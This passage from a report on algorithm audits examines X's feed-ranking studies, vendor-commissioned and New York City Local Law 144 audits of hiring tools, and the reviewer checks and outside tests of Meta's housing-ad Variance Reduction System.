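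None of the weights is tied to political leaning, and they don't explain what Huszár and colleagues found. A formula that gives everybody's replies the same weight can still spread one party's posts further if they attract more replies. A researcher would need the trained model and real users' histories to test that.

Readers also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. Some settings vary between groups of users because X is testing changes on them. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) checks its claims against one fixed version of the code, and cites a promise by Musk to update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, so even a careful reading may soon be out of date. In July 2026 Musk said he would invite outsiders to verify that the live system matched the public code. Such a check would fill the most important gap, but IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026) reported on July 25 that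 he had not named the auditors or explained how they would work.

### Experiments without the company's help

Researchers outside the company can study the feed without knowing its code, because users can show them what appears on their screens. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected both the ranked feed and a newest-first feed for the same people, so the comparison didn't depend on having two similar groups of users. They registered their plan in advance, which limits their ability to pick convenient results afterwards.

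The ranked feed contained more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose. Twitter's viewing records and code could not have shown whether users preferred these posts, since a person may reply to a post because she dislikes it. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but users may also have seen more posts that agreed with their existing views.

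Other outside audits have compared the feed with a weaker baseline. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found more content from the far-right AfD in the default feed than from any other party. Politicians from the governing SPD appeared 12 times less often than they posted. These results are not directly comparable with the finding by Huszár and colleagues that the feed amplified far-right parties less than moderate ones, because the two studies measured different things. A party with very popular posts can appear more often than it posts even if ranking favours it no more than other parties. The German study attributes the imbalance partly to such popularity and partly to unknown factors linked to party.

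Researchers have also begun replacing volunteers with software. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares the two feeds on accounts run by AI agents, using a version of the amplification measure from the Twitter study. Such an audit is easier to repeat than one that recruits people. But *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports the common criticism that a feed partly reflects its user's behaviour, so results from artificial accounts may not apply to real ones. Audits that use software in place of people also can't show whether a feed changes people's opinions.

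*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023. The researchers paid American X users, recruited through the polling company YouGov, to use either the ranked or the newest-first feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey. The researchers needed no help from X because users could already switch between the two feeds using tabs.

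About three-quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed before the experiment. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of turning ranking on for some people and off for others. The table gives the effects in percentage points:

| Outcome | Turning ranking on | 95% interval | Turning ranking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | 0.7 to 8.7 | +0.9 |
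| Calls the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | 1.8 to 13.0 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | 0.5 to 7.0 | +0.2 |

None of the effects in the last column is statistically significant. Turning ranking on or off also had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

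Several hundred participants agreed to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts and demoted those from traditional news organisations. People who moved to the ranked feed began following conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues found that users keep following such accounts after they turn ranking off. This would explain why turning ranking off had so little effect.

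It also changes how to read an earlier study that academics ran with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 US election. They switched Facebook and Instagram users to a newest-first feed and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. The study measured the effect of leaving a ranked feed, so it can't rule out that the feed had already influenced users.

The evidence for an effect on attitudes comes mainly from the 1,206 people who had been using the newest-first feed, and the intervals are wide. These people had rejected X's default setting, so ranking might affect a typical new user more strongly or less strongly than it affected them. About 15% of all participants said they had not mostly kept to their assigned feed, which probably made the measured effects smaller than the effects of actually switching feeds.

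Gauthier and colleagues tested the ranked feed as a whole, so they can't say which kind of post changed people's views. They cite another independent study that used a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down within X's ranked feed. Moving those posts changed how people felt about the other party, whereas the seven-week experiment by Gauthier and colleagues found no such change.

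X has since replaced its ranking system with a new one, Phoenix, and the 2023 results from these participants may not hold for it. Researchers were still comparing the two feeds in 2026, so they could run the experiment again without asking X.

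## Hiring tools: audits bought by vendors and New York City's published audits

Two American sellers of hiring software, pymetrics and HireVue, each paid outside auditors to examine a product in 2020. Both could then advertise a favourable result, but the pymetrics auditors had read the source code, while HireVue's had mainly interviewed people and read documents. In 2023 New York City began requiring yearly audits of some hiring tools, with published results, so the public can now compare dozens of audits.

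Nearly all these audits use the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If an employer advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. This is a rule of thumb, not the legal test of discrimination, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*, a study of the New York audits.

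### The pymetrics audit

Applicants assessed by pymetrics play twelve short games based on psychological experiments, and the software recommends those who play like the client's best current employees. For each job, pymetrics trains a model on game data from 50 to 100 such employees and from other people in its database. It then tests the model on more than 10,000 past players who have stated their sex and race. It promises not to release a model with an impact ratio below 0.8, whether the client accepts the top half of applicants or the top 30%.

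A team from Northeastern University tested that promise in the summer of 2020. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the terms. The company paid the university the full grant before the auditors delivered their findings, so it could not withhold money over a bad result. The auditors had to keep source code, data and internal manuals confidential, but they could publish everything else, however unflattering, after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. The company could comment on drafts, but the auditors had the final say. Christo Wilson, who led the team, also promised not to work for a competitor. He has posted that promise, the contract and the budget online in *Algorithm Audits*, so outsiders can judge the team's independence.

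The auditors received the program that the company's data scientists use to build models, as well as seven completed versions from work for clients, one of them with its full data. The company chose these examples, picking five at random. The auditors did not tell it what they planned to test. They asked five questions:

| Question | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as the company describes? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
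| Do the models use sex or race as an input? | No, the company uses them only to test finished models |
| Could a client get a biased model through the tests by supplying bad data? | The auditors tried and failed |
| Could an employee release a model without testing it? | The software allows it, but two people have to review each model |
| Does the method of filling in missing data hide bias? | It affects groups differently, but the model they tested still passed |

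Access inside the company let Wilson and colleagues see that nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the bias tests and uploading the model. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. Wilson and colleagues thought this was reasonable protection, but did not report any test of how often reviewers catch mistakes.

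The question about missing data arose because some players skip games. The company filled each gap with the median value for all players, which could make people from some groups look more typical than they were. The auditors filled the gaps in the test data in other ways and tested the same model again. The model still passed, even when they assumed the client would accept only the top 20%.

The auditors had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. They also did not examine whether the games predict who will do a job well. A lottery would satisfy the four-fifths rule, so passing does not show whether the tool is good at choosing employees. The auditors did not use outcome data, because the tests before release rely on past players, not on the people who later apply for the job. The company said it retests its models on real applicants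 and replaces any that fail, but the auditors did not check this.

At the request of pymetrics, the auditors removed a section on how the company trains its models before releasing their final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. The later conference paper has a less detailed account of the training and lists four pymetrics employees as co-authors. According to the paper, these employees helped with the background, design and discussion but did not alter the methods or results. The company passed the audit, and neither document describes any resulting change to the product.

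### The HireVue audit

HireVue hired ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's auditing firm. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the audit covered one use of one type of product, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The software scores recorded interview answers and games on eight qualities, such as adaptability. Employers then interview the highest-ranked candidates, reject the lowest and refer the rest to a human reviewer. The audit did not cover the custom assessments HireVue builds to predict results such as an applicant's future sales.

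ORCAA calls its method "an extended conversation". It asked HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the assessments could fail. It then met the company's experts, read their documentation and helped draw up a list of remedies. The Markup reported in *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that ORCAA did not look at the code or training data. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that the company had not restricted access.

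In the HireVue report, ORCAA does not analyse outcome data, though O'Neil later based her defence of black-box audits on that kind of analysis. The report describes how HireVue calculates impact ratios and when the company would refuse to release a model, but it does not give the ratio for any actual product. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's word that the company had carried out the remedies.

The audit led to one change that ORCAA describes in detail. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech. An analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring these answers by algorithm, and the difference disappeared. But the report does not give these candidates' scores after the change,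 so readers can't tell whether it helped them.

HireVue announced the result in January 2021. Anyone who accepted a legal agreement could download the eight-page report. Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, had to promise not to share the document in any way. He therefore could not quote it when he accused HireVue of misrepresenting it, as he explained in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* (2021). HireVue told The Markup that it had been transparent because it had made the report publicly available.

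The two texts support Engler's complaint. ORCAA wrote that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", referring to those it had audited. In its press release, HireVue (2021) replaced "the" with its own name in square brackets, which made the sentence seem to cover all its assessments. The release mentioned that the audit concerned an assessment for early-career candidates, but called this "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business, and that it had encouraged HireVue to pick a difficult one. Zuloaga replied that the chosen case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, also denied that the company had mischaracterised the audit, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*.

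HireVue announced in the same press release that it had stopped building facial analysis into new assessments. The company had begun this change before the audit, so the audit did not cause it. Public pressure is a likelier cause. The privacy group EPIC (2021) had complained to the Federal Trade Commission a year before the announcement, and Parker told VentureBeat that negative news coverage and an internal assessment had contributed to the decision.

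Ryan Carrier, who runs the audit certification group ForHumanity, dismissed both vendors' reports as "a consulting gig" in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). That description seems unfair to the Northeastern team, which tested a specific claim against code and data, but it fits the HireVue work better. In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Engler suggests that under clear standards the HireVue work might count only as a case study or review.

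Few companies bought even a limited audit. O'Neil told The Markup that lawyers often advised companies against hiring her, because a company that learns of a problem it can't fix loses "plausible deniability".

### What New York's law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, was meant to remove that choice. Employers and employment agencies may not use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates in the city that they use the tool and what it assesses. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

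The law applies to software that uses statistics, data analysis or machine learning to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. If an employer combines a software score with a recruiter's rating, the law covers the tool when the score counts for 60% of the decision but not when each counts for half, though applicants might notice no difference.

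Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. When someone finds no audit on a company's website, the company may be breaking the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may not use such a tool. Wright and colleagues (2024) call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which is true.

Under the city's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, an independent auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor, as large platforms do under EU law. These are therefore commissioned audits, even though the law calls the auditor independent.

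The published summary must give selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It must also give the number of applicants left out because the auditor did not know their sex or race. The law does not require tests for bias by age, disability or pregnancy. Groves and colleagues, as summarised by Gerchick and colleagues, attribute these omissions partly to industry lobbying. The law also sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though the ratio would be useful evidence for anyone suing under other discrimination laws.

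For tools that give scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median, even if the employer uses a much higher cutoff. If a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median, the published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 15 of them are men, the ratio at that cutoff is 0.05/0.15, or 0.33.

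### How pooling can hide a gap

Auditors may combine records from several employers that use the same tool. This gives them more data, but it can hide what happens at one employer, as in this invented example:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 60 of 250 (24%) | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |
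| Both together | 450 of 1,100 (40.9%) | 560 of 1,250 (44.8%) | 0.91 |

Employer A selects women at little more than half the rate of men, far below the four-fifths threshold. In the pooled figures, men instead appear to be at a slight disadvantage, because most of the women applied to B, which selects half of its applicants, while most of the men applied to A, which is more selective. Both employers could post the pooled ratio of 0.91 on their websites, and a woman applying to A would have no way to discover A's own ratio of 0.60.

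Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data had gone into the audit it posted. They found that audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington contained results that seemed to come from the same analyses. All four were audits of HireVue tools by DCI Consulting Group. The law allows audits to pool data, so this doesn't necessarily break any rule, but the matching figures can't show how each company treats its own applicants.

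### What the published audits contain

The city does not keep a public collection of the audits, so researchers had to find them themselves. Wright and colleagues searched employers' websites and found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, according to Gerchick and colleagues, who then spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking for more. By November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report estimates that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law would not cover all such software.

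The law allows auditors to use artificial "test data" when there are too few records of real applicants for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports used it. In some of these, a random number generator had supplied the applicants' scores, and in others every group had exactly the same selection rate, so the figures do not measure how the tool treats people.

Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits. The samples differ, but the two results are compatible. If an audit reports 20 ratios, each with an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one falls below is 1 − 0.96^20, or about 56%. Real ratios aren't independent, but the calculation shows why the 53% figure doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate, and a small group's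 ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance.

All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. Gerchick and colleagues found that in 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group was selected at less than four-fifths of the rate for a white group. The rest had no clear pattern.

The published ratios may also look better than those of hiring tools in general. An employer that gets a bad result can drop the tool or decide that the law doesn't apply, and the public may then never see the figures.

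Missing information about applicants creates further uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several it did not know this for most of them. For example, if an employer selects 100 of 200 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90. If there were also 50 applicants of unknown sex and all were women, the ratio would be 0.60 if the employer rejected them all (45 of 150 women selected) and 1.27 if it selected them all (95 of 150).

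Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds like these for the published audits. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That case assumes the missing applicants all belong to one group, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%, which is probably a better guide to the uncertainty.

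More than half the audits contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible when the divisor is the highest rate. Auditors had apparently disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues complained of trouble getting data and feared that the law's loose wording would let dishonest companies choose favourable figures. One auditing firm in Gerchick and colleagues' collection declared that tools "passed" even when it lacked data on the race or sex of most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which the firm had failed anyone. Advertising such a result as proof of fairness would be audit-washing, even if the audit complied with the law.

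### The state audits the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

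Timko and Schmidt describe the findings in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI, which sells these audits and could gain from stricter enforcement. The potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. The department had rarely used its own formal procedures or consulted the city's technology office.

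The department took its 32 companies from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so its review started from public scrutiny. But all 32 had already published an audit, so the review could not show how many other employers were using tools covered by the law without publishing one.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received only two in two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. The department told the state that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it had limited resources. But few complaints would be expected even if violations were common, because applicants usually learn about a tool from the employer's notice, and an employer that ignores the law is unlikely to post one. Some complaints may also never have reached the department.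 When the state's auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls did not reach it, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and closer reviews of published audits. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the state had found, though it might look at some. These changes could improve published audits but reveal little about employers that don't publish any.

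In 2026 the city council passed *Local Law No. 25*, which orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Local Law 144 requires employers to measure and disclose a disparity but does not itself forbid one. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois's human rights law has gone further by prohibiting the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, and it has also required employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

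Some employers responded to the New York law by avoiding the tools, as Columbia News Service reported in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). By September 2024, 25 companies had posted audits, and two of them had taken theirs down. This evidence doesn't establish how many employers stopped using a tool because it was biased, since some may have wanted only to avoid the cost or the risk of a lawsuit. It is also unclear whether applicants gained. Engler's Brookings paper cites a 2017 analysis of 28 studies that found no decline in hiring discrimination against African Americans over 25 years, and Local Law 144 does not require an audit when recruiters choose candidates without software.

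## Meta's housing ads: a settlement reviewer and outside researchers test the same system

New York's law covers software that ranks people who have already applied for a job. Advertising platforms can affect people's chances earlier, by deciding who finds out about a job or a flat. In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a US government lawsuit over its housing ads by agreeing to build a system that evens out who sees them. The consulting firm Guidehouse used figures supplied by Meta to confirm that Meta was meeting its targets. Academics who tested the system from outside by buying ads also found that it reduced the imbalance, but they found that it raised advertisers' costs and that the ads reached fewer people.

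### From targeting to delivery

An advertiser first chooses an audience for an ad, such as adults in one city. This step is called targeting. The platform then chooses which members of that audience see the ad, which is called delivery.

In 2016 ProPublica reported that Facebook's targeting tools let advertisers exclude users by race. In 2018 it reported that some employers were using them to show job ads only to men. Facebook settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance in 2019 and limited the targeting options for housing ads.

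Those limits could not prevent bias in delivery. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues ran pairs of ads to separate the platform's choices from the advertiser's. If two ads target the same audience with the same settings but one reaches mostly men and the other mostly women, the targeting can't explain the difference. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) write in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that this method revealed that Facebook's algorithms skewed delivery by sex and race even when the advertiser's targeting was neutral.

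By then the US housing department was already investigating, and it charged the company with discrimination in March 2019. The Justice Department sued in June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* calls this the first federal case to challenge algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The suit challenged targeting by protected traits, a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and the delivery algorithm.

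The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop using the lookalike tool for housing ads, build a system to correct delivery, and pay a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time. Meta denied wrongdoing, and the agreement contains no finding of liability, so no court has ruled on whether Meta's delivery algorithm broke the law.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

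Meta's new system, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), compares the people who could have seen an ad with those who did. It counts impressions, one for each time an ad appears on someone's screen.

The eligible ratio is the baseline. The eligible audience consists of users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Meta weights each user by the number of ads they saw in that time. If the audience is 100 men who each saw 200 ads and 100 women who each saw 300, the eligible ratio is 40% men and 60% women.

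The delivery ratio is each group's share of the impressions made by the ad in question. The system then calculates the variance:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If the eligible ratio is 50% men and 50% women, and the delivery ratio is 40% men and 60% women, the variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%. Out of 1,000 impressions, 400 would go to men and 600 to women, so Meta would have to move 100 from women to men to match the eligible ratio. The formula halves the sum because each moved impression would otherwise count twice, as a loss for one group and a gain for the other.

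For race, the formula adds up the differences for four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other. This single figure can hide the exclusion of a small group. If African Americans make up 10% of the eligible ratio and an ad reaches none of them because their whole share goes to white users, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%, which is just inside the looser of the settlement's two limits.

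Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but keeps no record of their race. It estimates race from surname and postal area, and assigns a user to a group if the estimated probability is above 50%. It then adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can infer one person's estimated race from them.

When an ad's delivery drifts from the baseline, VRS adjusts the ad's bids. Each time Meta has space to show a user an ad, it holds an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that user, and ranks them by this formula:

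total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Advertisers generally set only a budget, and Meta bids for them. Suppose Meta bids $10 for a flat ad with a quality score of 0.05, and predicts that a woman has a 2% chance of clicking and a man 1%. The ad's total value is 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25 for the woman and 0.15 for the man. If the best rival ad has a total value of 0.20 for both, only the woman sees the ad for the flat, even though the advertiser didn't ask to target women.

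VRS multiplies the bid by a number that depends on the latest measurement of variance. If it multiplies bids for men by 1.6, the ad's value for the man rises to 0.21 and he sees it. If it multiplies bids for women by 0.7, the value for the woman falls to 0.19 and she doesn't. Over thousands of auctions with different rivals, either change can bring delivery closer to the baseline, the first by showing the ad to more men and the second by showing it to fewer women. The settlement does not specify which Meta should prefer.

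The part of VRS that decides whether to raise or lower a bid uses the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user. It never receives the user's sex or race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system succeeds, the result is the same as if it had used those traits directly.

### What Guidehouse received and checked

The settlement sets targets for coverage, meaning the percentage of housing ads in each four-month period whose variance is no higher than 5% or 10%, so not every ad has to stay within those limits. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions do not count.

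Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays its fees, so these are commissioned audits, like those that New York employers buy. But the Justice Department had to consent to the choice, and if the two sides had disagreed, a court would have chosen. The reviewer also had to be someone who had not worked for either side on the case. Meta may mark information as confidential, and Guidehouse can then share it only with the government. The reports are public, and the Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five.

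Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the fifth report, covers May to August 2024. Meta gave Guidehouse one row of data per ad, with a scrambled identifier, the dates, the potential and actual impressions for each group, and Meta's own figure for the variance. Guidehouse recalculated the variance of every ad and then the coverage, in percent:

| Limit on variance | Required, ads with at least 300 impressions | Achieved | Required, ads with more than 1,000 | Achieved |
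|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2 | 93.7 | 91.7 | 95.1 |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3 | 86.3 | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| Race, 10% | 80.1 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 85.5 |
| Race, 5% | 56.8 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 68.8 |

Meta beat all eight targets, and Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly. The match provides limited reassurance because both companies applied the same formula to the same totals. Imana and colleagues write that the reviewer "simply computes" the figures from what Meta provides and has little ability to verify the totals.

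Guidehouse says it also tested Meta's procedures with artificial data, because it had no records of individual users or impressions for the period. It created 10 million artificial users, with surnames and postal areas, and 10,000 artificial ads. Meta ran these through the procedures it uses to sample the eligible audience and estimate race. Guidehouse carried out the same steps itself and compared the results.

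Meta's sampling proved unbiased. Women made up 56.66% of both the artificial audience and Meta's samples. The samples put the share of ads within the 5% limit for sex at 78.85%, when the correct figure was 79.43%, an error that would count against Meta. When Guidehouse estimated race with a stricter cutoff of 60% probability, coverage changed by about two percentage points or less, rising at one limit and falling at the other.

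Guidehouse also checked the real data for problems. For some ads, Meta had drawn very small samples of the eligible audience. For others, the number of impressions counted by sex differed from the number counted by race by more than 20%. Guidehouse recalculated coverage as if all these ads had failed. Coverage fell most for race at the 10% limit, from 83.8% to 83.0%, which was still above the required 80.1%.

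Imana and colleagues therefore understate the review's value, but their main objection stands. A test with artificial users can show that Meta's method works on correct data. If Meta had miscounted the impressions that real men and women received, the test would have produced the same result and the two sets of figures would still have matched.

The two accounts also differ on the noise that Meta adds to protect privacy. Imana and colleagues say Meta did not give the reviewer the settings that control the amount of noise, while Guidehouse says Meta's agreement with the Justice Department defines those settings. The amount matters because Meta could attribute differences between an outsider's measurements and its own to the noise.

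Guidehouse could ask for more information, but only what it needed to check the targets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* (2023) says that the court would make the final decision in any dispute over what Meta must provide. The targets don't cover money or the number of people an ad reaches, and Guidehouse received no data on costs.

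### Testing the system with $20 ads

Imana and colleagues bought the same ad twice, once with VRS and once without, and compared who saw it. They turned VRS on by declaring an ad to be about housing, which triggers the system automatically, according to public statements by Meta and the Justice Department. They needed no data from Meta, unlike the academics who studied its feeds during the 2020 election.

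The outside researchers could not use real housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to label them and may reject any that are unlabelled. They instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, and labelled one copy of each as housing. They expected the hair ad to go mainly to Black women and the golf ad to white men if nothing corrected the delivery.

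The researchers drew their audiences from North Carolina's public voter records, which list race and sex. Each audience had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Meta tells advertisers the sex of the people who saw an ad and roughly where they live, but not their race. For the race tests, the researchers included only Black voters from some areas and only white voters from others, so that they could tell a viewer's race from their location.

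Six ads, each tested for race and for sex on three audiences, made 36 pairs, or 72 ads in total. Each of the 72 ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, for a combined $1,440, and drew about 1,500 impressions on average.

Without VRS, variance was above 10% in all 18 race tests; with it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The tests for sex were less informative because 15 of those 18 ads were already below 5% without VRS. The race results clearly show that VRS reduced variance, and they were the first evidence of this that did not come from Meta's own records.

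The researchers had to estimate the baseline because they couldn't see how many ads each person had viewed in the past month. They averaged the delivery ratios of all the ads that ran with VRS, which gave 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% male and 55% female. This is partly circular, because they assumed that the system works and then measured how close the ads came to their own average. But Meta's tool for estimating audience size provides a separate check. By its estimates, 43% of the listed people whom Meta had matched to accounts were Black and 45% were male, almost the same as the researchers' baseline.

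Meta had also volunteered to use VRS for job and credit ads, which the settlement does not cover. The civil rights lawyer Peter Romer-Friedman told ProPublica at the time of the settlement that eliminating algorithmic bias had never been a question of feasibility but "a question of will". To see whether the voluntary version worked as well, Imana and colleagues ran the hair ad under all three labels:

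| How they declared the hair ad | Black share of its audience |
|---|---|
| No special category | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Compared with the estimated baseline of 42%, the job and credit versions had a variance of roughly 13% to 18%, above the limit for housing ads. Meta has published no numerical targets for job and credit ads, so it had not broken any. The test used only one ad on three audiences, and the gap may be smaller for other ads. But an employer who saw only the housing reports could easily have assumed that job ads received the same correction.

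### Fewer people for the same money

In the paired ads, the copies with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per person reached. The second figure mostly follows from the first, because both copies had the same budget. If $20 reaches 9.82% fewer people, the cost per person rises by about 11%. The gap between 11% and 12.02% probably comes from averaging over many pairs.

Some extra cost is unsurprising, since the uncorrected system selects the users it can win most cheaply for the advertiser. A city that wants everyone to hear about its new flats might consider a balanced audience worth having a tenth fewer viewers. It is harder to tell whether the people who had been missing out gained anything.

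The worse-served group gains nothing if Meta achieves balance by "levelling down", which means cutting the better-served group's access to match theirs. Suppose an ad reaches 600 women and 400 men, and the baseline is half and half. Meta could achieve balance by showing the ad to 500 of each, but also by showing it to 400 of each, which would cut 200 women from the audience without reaching any more men.

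Imana and colleagues compared the hair ad's reach by group in six pairs. In four, both groups saw less of the ad when VRS was on. In a fifth, one group's reach fell sharply without a matching gain for the other. The ad favoured Black users and women, so here the correction meant that fewer Black people saw it. A housing ad that favoured white users would presumably lose white viewers instead, but the hair ad result suggests that Black users might not gain many views. After publication, the researchers corrected a miscalculation in the figures for men and said it did not affect their conclusions.

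They also tried a much simpler correction, splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared the combined results with those of a single VRS campaign. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split budget reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. Fairer delivery therefore does not have to reduce the number of viewers, and the loss results from how Meta built its system.

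Imana and colleagues don't present this as a finished alternative. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, and most advertisers don't know the race of the people they want to reach. The settlement also bars housing advertisers from targeting by race, so Meta would have to do the splitting for them, with the same estimates VRS already uses. Advertisers could at least understand that method, whereas Meta doesn't tell them how VRS has changed their bids or costs.

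The size of the extra cost is less certain than the effect on variance. The two copies of each ad went to different audiences so that they would not bid against each other, but other advertisers may have competed more for one audience than the other. The study also attributes every effect of the housing label to VRS. If the label changes delivery in some other way, the 9.82% and 12.02% include that effect.

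None of the ads was for housing, all the viewers lived in one state, and $20 is a tiny budget. The researchers noticed that VRS took a few hours to have an effect, so it might correct delivery more fully in a campaign lasting weeks, but a one-day test can't show how much that would cost.

### What the targets do not count

A company can meet all eight of the settlement's targets and still leave people out, because the targets are based on impressions rather than people. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex has received half of the impressions. The variance from an even baseline is zero, although 100 men have seen the ad and only one woman has. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad. Meta already reports reach to advertisers, so this should not be difficult.

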